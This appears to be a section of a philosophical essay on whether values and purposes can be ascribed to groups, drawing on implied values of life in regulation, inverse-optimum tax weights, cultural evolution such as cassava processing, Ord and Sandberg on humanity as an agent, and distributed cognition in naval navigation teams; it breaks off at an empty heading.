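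The spread in costs doesn't by itself show that American policy is inconsistent. A government that adopted all 587 measures would consistently value a year of life at more than $10 billion. It would be inconsistent only if it adopted expensive measures while rejecting cheap ones, as in the example of the two rules. Tengs and colleagues count any strategy that reduces the risk as a measure, whether or not anyone has adopted it, so an observer would also need to know which measures were in use.

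People may also have reasons to treat some risks differently. They might think it worse for a factory to poison its neighbors than for a driver to crash his own car, and be willing to pay more to prevent the poisoning. An observer could then ascribe two values to the society instead of one. But if she added a new value for every decision that didn't fit, she couldn't predict the next decision.

### The states that raised their speed limits

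In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (2004), reasoned that states which did so must have valued the time their drivers saved more than the lives lost. The decision to raise the limit therefore puts an upper bound on the value a state places on a life, while a decision to adopt a safety rule puts a lower bound on it.

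Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that raising the speed limit increased speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours, or a little over 14 years, for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third of that amount. They then used differences in how likely states were to raise the limit to estimate the value itself instead of an upper bound. In their working paper, the results were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

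The inference assumes that legislators in 1987 knew roughly what would happen, but they couldn't have known what researchers would later find. If they expected half as many deaths, they thought they were gaining 250,000 hours for each life lost, and the upper limit on the value they placed on a life doubles to about $3.1 million. If they instead thought an hour on the road was worth only half the average wage, the limit falls by half. We can't tell from the decision alone which of these beliefs they held, just as we can't tell from seeing a man walk into the rain without an umbrella whether he expects to stay dry.

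The estimate also does not give a value for the United States as a whole. If a state faced the same trade-off, made the same calculation and kept its old limit, it must have valued a life at more than $1.54 million.

### The values that agencies state

US agencies also state how much they think it is worth spending to prevent a death. They call this the value of a statistical life, because it concerns small risks to many people and not any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012.

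Analysts used to disagree even about what such a figure should measure. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programs, 24 of which put a dollar value on lives. Fifteen of those 24 used the earnings that people would lose by dying early, a method that gives little value to retired people's lives.

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles in the air (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). It had been valuing each life at roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast (2026). The agency explained that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" (quoted in The Regulatory Review: *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, 2026).

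In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it was changing its guidance on valuing lives. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the 2024 guidance had valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice that of an adult, or up to about $26 million. The commission now uses one figure for all ages.

These stated values are easier to ascribe than implied ones, because each agency is an organized group and the figure is its official position. But an agency's decisions can imply a value whether or not it states one. The Environmental Protection Agency announced its change in a rule on gas turbines that will cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch. If an outside researcher found that the rule prevented one death a year and had no other benefits, she could conclude that the agency was willing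 to impose costs of at least $22.6 million to prevent a death. According to The Republic, an agency spokesperson said that not monetizing health effects doesn't mean not valuing them. An interpretivist can agree, and infer how much the agency values them from its decisions.

### Weights on rich and poor

Economists can infer values from taxes too. In the standard theory of taxation, they start with a judgment about how much an extra dollar matters at each level of income and work out which tax schedule would do the most good. In the inverse-optimum method, they start with the existing schedule and work out how much an extra dollar would have to matter at each level of income for that schedule to be the best one available.

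Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, explains the logic with a small tax cut. Suppose the government gives $1 to everyone who earns close to *y* dollars. This would cost exactly $1 per person if nobody changed their behavior. But some people will earn a little more or less in order to qualify, which changes how much tax they pay. The full cost per person is

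g(y) = 1 + FE(y),

where FE(y) is the revenue the government loses through these changes in behavior. It is negative if the government gains revenue.

Let χ(y) be the weight on an extra dollar for someone who earns *y*. Each dollar the government spends on people who earn *y* then produces a benefit of χ(y)/g(y). If this ratio were higher for nurses than for surgeons, the government could do more good by cutting taxes for nurses and raising them for surgeons. The ratio must therefore be the same for everyone under the best tax schedule, so the weights must be proportional to g(y).

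Hendren estimated g(y) from all US income tax returns for 2012 and earlier research on how people respond to taxes. Giving $1 to people with the lowest incomes cost the government about $1.15, partly because some of them adjusted their earnings to get larger tax credits. Giving $1 to those with the highest incomes cost about $0.65, because lower tax rates led them to report more income. A government that thought this tax schedule was the best possible would therefore value a dollar for the poorest about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the richest.

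The result depends on how taxpayers behave as well as on the law. For people with high incomes, Hendren's formula reduces to

g = 1 − ε α τ / (1 − τ),

where τ is the tax rate on an extra dollar and ε measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share of that dollar they keep. The third quantity, α, measures how quickly the number of people falls as income rises, and is about 1.5 near the top. With Hendren's main estimate of 0.3 for ε, a tax rate of 44% gives a weight of 0.65. If ε were 0.1 the weight would be 0.88, and if it were 0.5 the weight would be 0.41. So if high earners became more responsive to taxes, the country would appear to care less about them, though nobody had changed the law or their mind.

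The method also finds a separate weight for each level of income, which lets it fit almost any tax schedule. A schedule with 100 tax rates yields 100 weights, so listing the weights is no shorter than listing the rates. The weights would be better evidence of what a government wants if they followed a simple rule, or if they stayed the same when the government adjusted its taxes to changes in people's incomes and behavior.

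### Four Dutch parties

Dutch political parties are a better test of the method. Before each election, the major parties send detailed tax plans to the CPB, a bureau for economic policy analysis, which publishes estimates of their effects. A party is an organized group that chooses its own plan, so there is less doubt about whose decision the plan is.

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, calculated the weights implied by four parties' plans for the 2002 election. They used the bureau's assumptions about how people respond to taxes, so they are less likely to have ascribed values to a party based on figures it had never seen.

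As expected, the left-wing parties' plans gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties' plans. But all four gave the most weight to people with middle incomes. In the existing tax system, the weights rose from the working poor up to about the 25th percentile of earnings, stayed level until about the median, and then fell, becoming slightly negative at the top. A weight is negative when the top tax rate is so high that lowering it would bring in more money. Taken literally, this means that a party would give up revenue to make the rich worse off.

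These weights are hard to accept as the parties' values. The negative ones disappear if people respond half as strongly to taxes as the bureau assumed, so a party that doubted the bureau's figures may just have wanted the revenue. The Socialist Party also proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, which implies that it cared much more about families just below that income than about those just above it. The party more likely wanted a cutoff and had to put it somewhere.

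The extra weight on middle incomes is more robust. It remained when the researchers changed their assumptions about how people respond, and when they analyzed different types of household separately. But a party that cared most about the poor might write the same plan if it needed middle-income voters to win. Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" because a party's plan reflects its electoral strategy as well as its views about who deserves more.

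Jacobs and colleagues also found that the parties wanted to change very little. Measured by their variance, the weights in the parties' plans differed from those of the existing system by 2% to 3% for Labor and the conservative liberals, 5% for the Christian Democrats and 14% for the Socialists. An observer could therefore have predicted most of each plan by assuming the party would leave taxes roughly unchanged. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that parties may avoid large changes because they will have to form a coalition after the election, or because groups that benefit from the current system can block reform.

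### A value that nobody chose

Critics can object that the numbers inferred from regulations and taxes are by-products of decisions that people made for other reasons, and shouldn't be called a society's values. No state legislature voted to value a life at $1.54 million or less, and Congress never decided that a dollar matters 1.77 times as much to the poor as to the rich.

Two separate agencies may have made the decisions about factory emissions and highway barriers. If the environmental agency would pay $60 million to prevent a death and the highway agency would pay $2 million, each made the right decision by its own standard. The inconsistency appears only when an observer treats the agencies as one chooser, as with Dina and Eli's shopping.

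The agency may also have adopted the rule because it had to by law. Suppose a statute requires the environmental agency to cut emissions as far as technology allows, whatever the cost. Adopting the $200 million rule then shows that the agency obeys the law, and the legislators who passed that law decades ago may have had no idea what it would cost. Even where an agency must consider costs, it may have a lot of freedom in how it does so. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency's air office, told NPR that the agency has no enforceable legal duty to weigh costs and benefits in any particular way (Bracewell, 2026).

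Lobbying could explain why the barriers were rejected. A few construction companies or trucking firms might know exactly how much a rule would cost them and campaign against it, while the ten people it would save don't know that it would save them.

Finally, the officials may have had the numbers wrong. Suppose they believed that the emissions rule would prevent 40 deaths instead of 4, and that the barriers would prevent 2 instead of 10. Adopting the emissions rule would then imply a value of at least $5 million, and rejecting the barriers would imply a value of at most $15 million. A value of $10 million would explain both decisions. An observer therefore needs independent evidence of what officials believed, and agencies often provide it by publishing their estimates.

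Those estimates can differ greatly from outsiders' estimates. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis of the Environmental Protection Agency's case for abolishing the standards. The agency projected a net benefit, but in the analysis, correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors turned this into a net loss of $670 billion. Someone who inferred the agency's values from the corrected figures would conclude that it was willing to sacrifice $670 billion for something, even though the agency's own figures showed no net loss.

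An interpretivist can answer that it is possible to have a value without choosing it. A man who never wears a seat belt hasn't decided what his life is worth, but an observer might still estimate how much risk he accepts to avoid a minor inconvenience and use that to predict whether he will buy a smoke alarm.

The other explanations are a more serious problem for interpretivists because they make different predictions. If a statute explains the emissions rule, amending it could change the agency's decisions within a year, even if public attitudes stayed the same. If lobbying explains the rejection of the barriers, the next rule's chances depend on who would have to pay for it. An observer who knew only the implied value of a life would miss both effects. A description of a society's agencies, laws and interest groups will therefore often predict its policy better than a single set of values.

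### Where implied values remain useful

It may be easier to ascribe values to a single agency that is free to choose its own projects. Suppose a highway agency considered 40 projects, adopted the 20 that cost less than $12 million per death avoided, and rejected the 20 that cost more than $16 million. An observer who ascribes to it a value of $14 million per death avoided can summarize all these decisions with one number and predict its decisions on new kinds of projects, such as gates at railroad crossings. This would be good evidence that the agency values preventing deaths at about that rate, even if the figure doesn't appear in its guidelines. It would be much weaker evidence about what the country values, since other agencies may behave differently.

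Implied values can also expose trade-offs people would want to know about. A government that rejected the emissions rule and adopted the barriers would save six more lives and $170 million. Officials might have a good reason not to switch, but given the comparison, they have to state it. An observer can make the comparison knowing only what each rule costs and how many deaths it prevents, without assuming that the society has any values of its own.

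Hendren similarly uses the weights on rich and poor as prices. Because of how people respond to taxes, the government can turn $1 for the poorest into about $1.77 for the richest by making taxes less progressive. He uses these prices to adjust economic growth for rising inequality. Average US household income after taxes rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. Hendren estimates that the increase would have been only about $15,000 if the government had used taxes to share the gains equally, because higher taxes on the rich would have reduced what they earned. This estimate would be just as informative if citizens had no shared view of inequality.

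## Purposes ascribed to traditions, civilizations and humanity

Economists infer the value of a life from a legislature's speed limit, though no legislature chose that value. Many customs also seem to serve purposes that nobody chose. For example, a recipe may protect people from a poison they have never heard of. An observer might ascribe this purpose to the cooks, to their society or to the custom itself. Some writers on the distant future go further and ascribe aims and a character to humanity. But a custom or a species can have a striking effect without anyone or anything aiming at it.

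### Reasons that nobody had

Some birds that nest on the ground pretend to have a broken wing when a fox approaches. The fox follows the parent, which looks like an easy meal, and the parent flies off once the fox is far from the chicks. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, spelled out the reasoning that would justify this trick. The bird can't defend its chicks, the fox will soon find them unless something distracts it, and it will chase a bird that it thinks it can catch. The bird probably doesn't work all this out. In a passage reprinted on the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett said that nobody had recognized this rationale, including the bird and its ancestors. Birds that happened to behave this way lost fewer chicks, so the behavior spread.

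Dennett called this a free-floating rationale, a reason a trait or practice exists even though nobody ever thought of that reason. He later described natural selection as an "automatic reason finder" (also quoted in New Savanna), which improves designs over many generations without a mind. His 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* summed up the idea as "competence without comprehension". The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* explains that the rationale is implicit in a creature's design but absent from its mind. People have free-floating rationales too, and The New York Review of Books gives digesting a meal as an example.

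A free-floating rationale differs from a desire because it explains how the bird came to behave as it does, while a desire would help an observer predict what the bird will do next. An observer could test whether the bird wants the fox to follow by watching what it does when the fox ignores it. If the bird comes back and limps more conspicuously, it is useful to ascribe that desire to it, even though it might have no idea that it is saving its chicks.

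New Savanna's writer objects that free-floating rationales are redundant because they don't make anything more predictable. The objection is fair if we already know which birds lost fewer chicks and why. But biologists seldom know a trait's history, and a guess about its rationale can suggest where to look. If the broken-wing trick protects chicks that a fox could reach, it should be rarer among birds that nest high in trees. The danger is that a clever observer can invent a rationale for any trait. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint in 1979, comparing their colleagues to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who thought noses existed to hold up spectacles.

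Dennett extended the idea to culture. He treats words, tunes and techniques as memes, behaviors that people copy from one another and that can spread or die out as genes do. One of his examples comes from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote in 1908 about the fishing boats of Brittany. Boatbuilders copied the boats that came back, and badly made ones sank before anyone could copy them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Dennett thinks deliberate design has become more common, which Stuart Ritchie summarized in The Spectator as human culture moving from bottom-up to top-down over thousands of years.

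*Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's book, criticizes him for letting nearly every feature of natural selection vary when he applies it to culture, which can make it hard to say what the theory predicts. The idea is easier to judge by looking at particular customs.

### Bitter cassava

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a starchy root that is a staple in the tropics. Bitter varieties contain chemicals that release cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make the bitter roots safe to eat. Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the liquid, fiber and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but let the fiber and starch sit for two more days before baking them into bread. The work takes about a quarter of the women's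 day.

Henrich asks what would happen if a mother tried to save time. She might think the point was to remove the bitter taste, and find that boiling the roots was enough. Boiling also prevents the vomiting and diarrhea that come from eating a lot of cyanide at once. Her family would seem fine for years, and then some of them might develop goiters or lose the use of their legs. She would be unlikely to connect these illnesses with a step she had dropped long before. Henrich concludes that people kept the full procedure because they trusted what their elders did, and that it developed as people copied healthier and more successful neighbors.

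Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept this only in part. The early, laborious steps remove most of the cyanide, and anyone can notice the results, because the food is less bitter and doesn't make people sick. Only the last step, the two-day wait, seems to need blind trust, but waiting takes very little effort. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich used, also told Mercier and Morin that waiting makes the bread taste more like sourdough and improves its texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made bread.

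So the Tukanoans may wait for the same reason that other bakers let dough rise. But Mercier and Morin admit that people might like sour bread only because they grew up with it. They suggest testing this by giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait. Even if most preferred the sour kind, Henrich could say that the taste for it spread because it kept people healthy. The taste would then have a free-floating rationale, as the bird's limp does.

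Where people are short of food or time, custom may not protect them. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* concerns konzo, a disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that paralyzes the legs and is linked to cyanide in cassava. In Idjwi, one of the three areas, the standard method of preparing the roots made them safe within four days when the researchers tried it. Yet people there had high levels of a substance the body makes from cyanide. The researchers suggest that people may follow the method for the cassava they sell but take shortcuts with what they eat at home.

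### A wheel that improved over generations

We can't watch the Tukanoans' ancestors develop their recipe, but Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the process in a laboratory in Lille, France. Students had to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could set at any of 12 distances from the hub. The wheel turns faster if the weights are close to the hub, and starts better if the top weight is farther out than the others.

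The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Each then took a test of understanding, saying which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. In the 14 chains where students passed on only their settings, the average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour in the first position to 145.7 in the fifth (the fastest possible was about 154). The average test score hardly changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

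In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The wheels in these chains improved at about the same rate. Many of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two principles, and students who inherited a theory about one principle learned less about the other.

Other researchers doubted that the test had measured understanding. For each pair of wheels, students could also answer that there was no difference, which was never correct. Someone who ignored that option and flipped a coin would have averaged 5, which is more than the students scored. François Osiurak and colleagues repeated the experiment in Lyon with a longer test that left the option out. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, reports that understanding improved along with the wheels.

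In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) reported a third version, run with 90 people in Gothenburg. Test scores had no clear relation to wheel speed, but participants who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it asked participants to compare pairs of wheels, though they had practiced building them. Olivier Morin pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that even the students in Lille didn't change the weights at random.

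In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd had replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They argued that people also need to learn from one another, because working everything out alone would take too much time and energy. Both sides can be right, because people can pass on and improve a technique that they only partly understand.

The experiment is weaker evidence for purposes that nobody has, because every student wanted a fast wheel, could see how fast it went, and earned more money if it was faster. They just didn't fully understand what made it fast. Henrich's claim about cassava is bolder, because the Tukanoans don't know that the last step prevents slow poisoning, so they can't be aiming to prevent it.

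### Elster's demand for a mechanism

The social theorist Jon Elster thought that social scientists were too quick to explain customs by their benefits. In work from the late 1970s and early 1980s, he held that a benefit *Y* explains a practice *X* in a group *Z* only if five conditions hold:

1. *Y* is an effect of *X*.
2. *Y* is good for *Z*.
3. The people who keep up *X* do not intend *Y*.
4. The members of *Z* do not recognize *Y*, or do not realize that *X* causes it.
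5. *Y* helps to maintain *X* through a feedback loop that passes through *Z*.

The third and fourth conditions exclude cases in which people follow a practice because they know it is useful, since we can explain those cases by people's intentions. Elster complained that social scientists tended to show that a practice was useful and then simply assume the feedback loop existed.

The early steps in preparing cassava fail the fourth condition, because people can tell that they make the food less bitter and prevent sickness. The two-day wait meets the first four conditions, so only the feedback condition remains in question. On Henrich's account there is a feedback loop, because families who waited were healthier and others copied them. If people wait only because they like sour bread, and would like it just as much if it had no effect on their health, then better health is a fortunate side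 effect.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good reason to believe such an explanation before we know the mechanism. Cohen wanted to defend Marx's view that societies have the economic structures they do because those structures help production grow. He pointed out that naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have certain features because those features are useful, without knowing how usefulness produced them. On his account, the evidence should be that societies generally tend to adopt a practice when it would benefit them.

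Henrich's discussion of spices shows what such evidence might look like. Many spices kill bacteria, which spoil meat faster in hot weather. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world and found that people in hotter climates used more spices, and more of the ones that kill bacteria best. They could only speculate about how this came about, but people may again have copied healthier families.

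Elster answered Cohen that a third factor could produce such a pattern. For example, hot countries might use more spices because more spices grow there. The same problem arises with cassava. People usually just boil the varieties low in cyanide and take more trouble over the others, where it would benefit them more. But the low-cyanide varieties are also less bitter, so taste alone could explain the difference. Cohen is right that we don't need to know every detail of the mechanism, but we do need enough evidence to rule out such alternatives, and finding the mechanism is often the best way to get it.

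### Whose purpose it is

Even when a benefit explains a practice, it may be unclear whose purpose the practice serves. Henrich describes how the Naskapi of Labrador decided where to hunt caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. If hunters always return to where they last found caribou, the caribou learn to stay away. Choosing a place at random may therefore work better, and the cracks were probably close to random.

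The hunters' purpose was to find out where the caribou were, not to choose at random. Henrich thinks they might have given up the ritual if they had learned what it really did. We don't need to ascribe the purpose of choosing at random to the Naskapi as a group either. The group benefited, but it didn't monitor its hunting and adjust the ritual to keep it random.

We might instead ascribe the purpose to the practice itself. This makes most sense for practices that spread despite harming people. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't send it on may benefit nobody, including its original author, and it contains the threat because letters without one were copied less. Dennett compares memes to viruses, some of which harm their hosts. But saying that a chain letter "wants" people to copy it adds little to the observation that frightening letters get copied. Notre Dame's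 commentary on Henrich similarly notes that a tradition can survive without being moral, true or efficient.

The philosopher Samir Okasha (2018) argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that biologists can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose. A hare's ears, eyes and legs, for example, all help it to survive and reproduce. This unity can break down even within one animal. Some genes in mice disable sperm that don't carry them, which helps those genes to spread but makes the mouse less fertile.

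The steps of the cassava recipe have a kind of unity, since they all help to make good, safe bread. But the parts of an oven have the same kind of unity, so while an agent must have unity, having it isn't enough to make something an agent. A whole society's customs often lack even this unity. A village may have a recipe that protects people's health and a custom of smoking that damages it, and each can persist for its own reasons. The aim of keeping its people healthy would then fit the village's recipe but not its smoking.

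Agents and customs also respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose farmers bred a cassava with no cyanide that tasted just as bitter. A cook whose only reason for waiting two days was to remove the cyanide would stop waiting as soon as she heard about the new variety. A custom with the same rationale might continue for generations, until people saw that those who had dropped it did just as well. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues for this reason that people often need to know why a technique works to adapt it to new conditions.

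### The character of humanity

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power faster than wisdom. He proposes treating "humanity itself as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", and asking about its virtues and vices. Humanity might be imprudent if it ignores risks to its own survival, or impatient if it abandons projects that take a century. Ord grants that humanity is not a coherent agent. He says that one could treat these virtues as morally fundamental or simply as a way to diagnose weaknesses.

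It is unclear what Ord is diagnosing. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, notes that Ord writes as if humanity were separate from the people who make it up. Ord says that extinction would destroy "our potential", but Finneron-Burns, at 40, expects to live about 43 more years and make no great discoveries. So the potential must belong to something that would continue even if all its present members were replaced. If that thing includes everyone who has ever lived or will live, it is hard to interpret as an agent. People alive today can learn from the dead and plan for the unborn, but most members of this group can't respond to one another.

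Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, defends the idea more fully. He defines a civilization as a cohesive social structure that is highly coordinated across time and space and changes its environment in an organized way, for reasons that persist over long periods. He counts a trait as a civilizational virtue if a civilization has developed it, rather than having it from the start, and if it is valuable for its own sake or for its results. Most of the people in the civilization needn't have the trait themselves. For example, individual scientists may be biased while science as an institution gradually weeds out their mistakes.

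Sandberg argues that civilizations have differed in character. The Vikings colonized new places opportunistically, by spending a winter there and then settling. The classical Greeks planned their colonies in advance, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbors. He suggests that these civilizations differed in traits such as how much they valued future gains and how willing they were to take risks. If past civilizations had characters, a global civilization could too.

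However, an observer who calls humanity impatient should compare that description with simpler ones. If countries spend too little on preventing pandemics, humanity may be impatient, or each country may be leaving the work to the others. The Dutch have maintained dikes for centuries, and most of the benefit goes to the Netherlands. If countries are often patient about projects that benefit themselves but neglect those whose benefits they share, the main problem is a lack of cooperation, and calling humanity impatient suggests the wrong remedy.

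### Macrohistory and markets

Sandberg considers an objection from macrohistory, the search for general laws in the history of whole societies. If such laws fix what humanity does regardless of what its members intend, then humanity's conduct is neither virtuous nor vicious. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade said of man that "as a whole he is a mathematical problem". Sandberg compares this view to the physics of gases, where you can predict pressure without following each molecule because the details average out. He calls this scale separation.

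Sandberg replies that history often lacks scale separation. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that new ideas change history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small events can also have large effects, just as a single slipping grain of rock can set off an earthquake. The 1944 conference at Bretton Woods created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and Sandberg thinks the outcome depended on the particular people there and on a fair amount of chance. A critic might say that history is therefore too chaotic for humanity to have a character, but Sandberg answers that people build institutions, such as the medieval Catholic Church, that make collective action more regular.

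This reply helps to show that humanity's future is open, but it doesn't help interpretivists much. They need humanity's behavior to be predictable, and they needn't mind if general laws determine it. If the course of the world economy depended on who happened to attend a meeting in 1944, ascribing beliefs and desires to humanity would not have predicted it. The institutions are more predictable, but they are organized groups, and a church can have aims that the rest of humanity doesn't share.

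Sandberg is more skeptical about markets. Traders who care only about themselves may make everyone richer, but neither they nor the market reflects on how to do so. Sandberg thinks such a market would be virtuous under one account of collective virtue, which requires only that a group reliably behave well. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's account would rule this out, since it requires members to commit themselves to a good end because it is good.

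Humanity also has difficulty passing this test. In Sandberg's account of how humanity became greener, scientists noticed environmental risks, activists publicized them, and governments and international organizations responded with laws and treaties. This process involved much more reflection than a market does, but most of that reflection took place in particular organizations. Sandberg himself doubts that humanity is autonomous now, because states answer to no higher authority and global institutions have little control over what people do together. He thinks it may become more autonomous as coordination improves, perhaps with help from AI systems.

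### Does humanity want a warmer planet?

Strohmaier's example of humanity's supposed intention to warm the planet is useful because ascribing that intention correctly predicts two centuries of digging up coal, drilling for oil and clearing forests. But as Sandberg remarks, "Nobody really desires climate change". The obvious alternative is that people want cheap energy and that warming is a side effect. Both descriptions fit most of the record, so we need to ask what people would do if they could get cheap energy without warming the planet.

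| Change in circumstances | If humanity wants warming | If humanity wants cheap energy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy becomes much cheaper than fossil fuels | It keeps burning fossil fuels or finds another way to warm the planet | It switches to clean energy |
| Someone finds a cheap way to warm the planet that produces no energy | It uses it | It ignores it |

In general, an effect is a goal if the system would change its behavior to keep producing it, and a side effect if the system would let it stop once it could get what it wanted another way. Tire wear is a side effect of a commuter's driving, because if she took the train one day, she wouldn't find another way to wear down her tires.

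Real cases, as well as imagined ones, suggest that humanity isn't trying to warm the planet. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and countries built far more of them. Releasing sulfur hexafluoride, which companies use to insulate electrical equipment, would be a cheap way to warm the planet. Over a century, a ton of it traps more than 20,000 times as much heat as a ton of carbon dioxide, yet nobody releases it for that purpose. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals were also powerful greenhouse gases, so an agent that wanted warming would have had a reason to keep them.

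If cheap clean energy appeared, humanity would probably not look for other ways to warm the planet, so it is a mistake to say that it intends the warming now. The mistake is tempting partly because people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful, as experiments on the Knobe effect have found. People can still be to blame for warming they don't intend. Someone who knows that her factory is poisoning a river is responsible for the harm even if she would gladly switch to a cleaner process that cost no more.

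It also does not follow that humanity itself wants cheap energy. Billions of people want to heat their homes and run their businesses without spending too much, and knowing this is enough to predict that many would switch to a cheaper source and where the change would be slow. A single agent that wanted cheap energy would close a coal plant as soon as replacing it saved money overall, but the plant's owner, its workers and the town that depends on its taxes may all have reasons to keep it open.

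## Stricter tests based on how a group processes information

To find out whether humanity wants cheap energy, an observer can look at what humanity does. Cognitive scientists usually also want to know how behavior comes about. They study how a mind's parts take in information, transform it and use it to control what the whole does. By this standard, a group has a mind only if its members and their tools together take in and transform information and use it to control what the group does. This is close to the functionalism that Strohmaier preferred to Tollefsen's account of committees. Such a test can exclude a crowd whose movements are easy to predict and include a swarm of bees.

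### Finding a ship's position

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who worked for the US Navy as a research psychologist, began the project that became *Cognition in the Wild*. He studied how navigation teams on naval ships work out where they are. When a ship is near land, the team has to do this every few minutes. Olle Blomberg, in a review of a later book that draws on the study, describes a slightly simplified version of the procedure:

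1. Two sailors called bearing takers each point a telescopic sight at a landmark on the coast and read off its direction.
2. They report the two directions over a telephone circuit to a third sailor, who writes them in a log.
3. The plotter, who stands next to the log, draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the direction reported.
4. The ship is where the lines cross.

If a lighthouse is due north of the ship, for example, the ship must be somewhere on a line running south from the lighthouse. If a church tower is also due east of the ship, the ship must be where that line crosses a line running west from the tower.

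Each step is trivial for the person doing it, but Hutchins argued that the steps together compute the ship's position. The bearing takers don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the coast. In a Navy research report, Hutchins and a coauthor add that sailors learn the jobs in the order in which information travels, starting with the simple job of taking readings. An experienced plotter has therefore probably done the earlier jobs and may recognize other people's mistakes in them.

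Hutchins concluded that the team and its instruments formed a cognitive system. A skeptic would say that only the plotter knows where the ship is, and that the others merely help him work it out.

### Huebner's specialized parts

Bryce Huebner, one of the philosophers who compared American and Hong Kong attitudes to group feelings, turned examples like this into a general theory in *Macrocognition* (2014). The title is his word for cognition that a group carries out through the interaction of specialized parts. He agrees with interpretivists that a group has a mind only if observers can make sense of its behavior from the intentional stance. But he thinks the group must also contain a network of specialized parts that exchange information and jointly produce its behavior. He thinks such networks provide the best general account of how individual minds work, so a group should meet the same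 standard.

He also gives three rules for when not to posit a collective mind. Observers shouldn't do so if:

- the group is organized to carry out the goals of a few powerful or intelligent people;
- its behavior results from individuals following simple rules, as a traffic jam does;
- the members already have the same kind of ability that the observer wants to ascribe to the group, and the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs.

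These rules exclude some groups that other philosophers regard as clear cases of group agency. In another review of the book, Bill Wringe writes that Huebner thinks the scientists of the Manhattan Project had no collective mind because they were carrying out J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals. The board that voted on a new plant fails the third rule because it does nothing more sophisticated than any of its members could do, which is to consider demand and timing and draw a conclusion. Huebner accepts Hutchins's navigation team, crime scene investigation teams and some large collaborations in particle physics, such as those at CERN, but not research in molecular biology.

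Wringe thinks the rules may be better suited to a scientist who wants to explain a group than to someone who has to deal with it. A supplier negotiating with the Manhattan Project might well have treated it as a single agent, even if all its plans could be traced to Oppenheimer. Wringe also doubts that a science of collective minds would have much to discover, because the groups Huebner accepts seem to work in very different ways.

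Huebner answers the skeptic about the plotter by arguing that the lines on the chart both inform the plotter and play a part in the team's work, much as activity in one area of the brain guides processing in another. Blomberg finds this convincing, but thinks it shows only that the lines represent the ship's position for the team in the sense that a bee's dance represents a food source for the colony. To represent the position as the plotter does, he thinks, the team would have to be sensitive to the standards that make a reading correct or incorrect. The best evidence of that would come from its dealings with others, for instance if it withdrew a position after the captain challenged it. Huebner himself thinks groups are unlikely to be believers in the fullest sense, and compares some collective minds to those of honeybees or cats.

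### How a swarm breaks a tie

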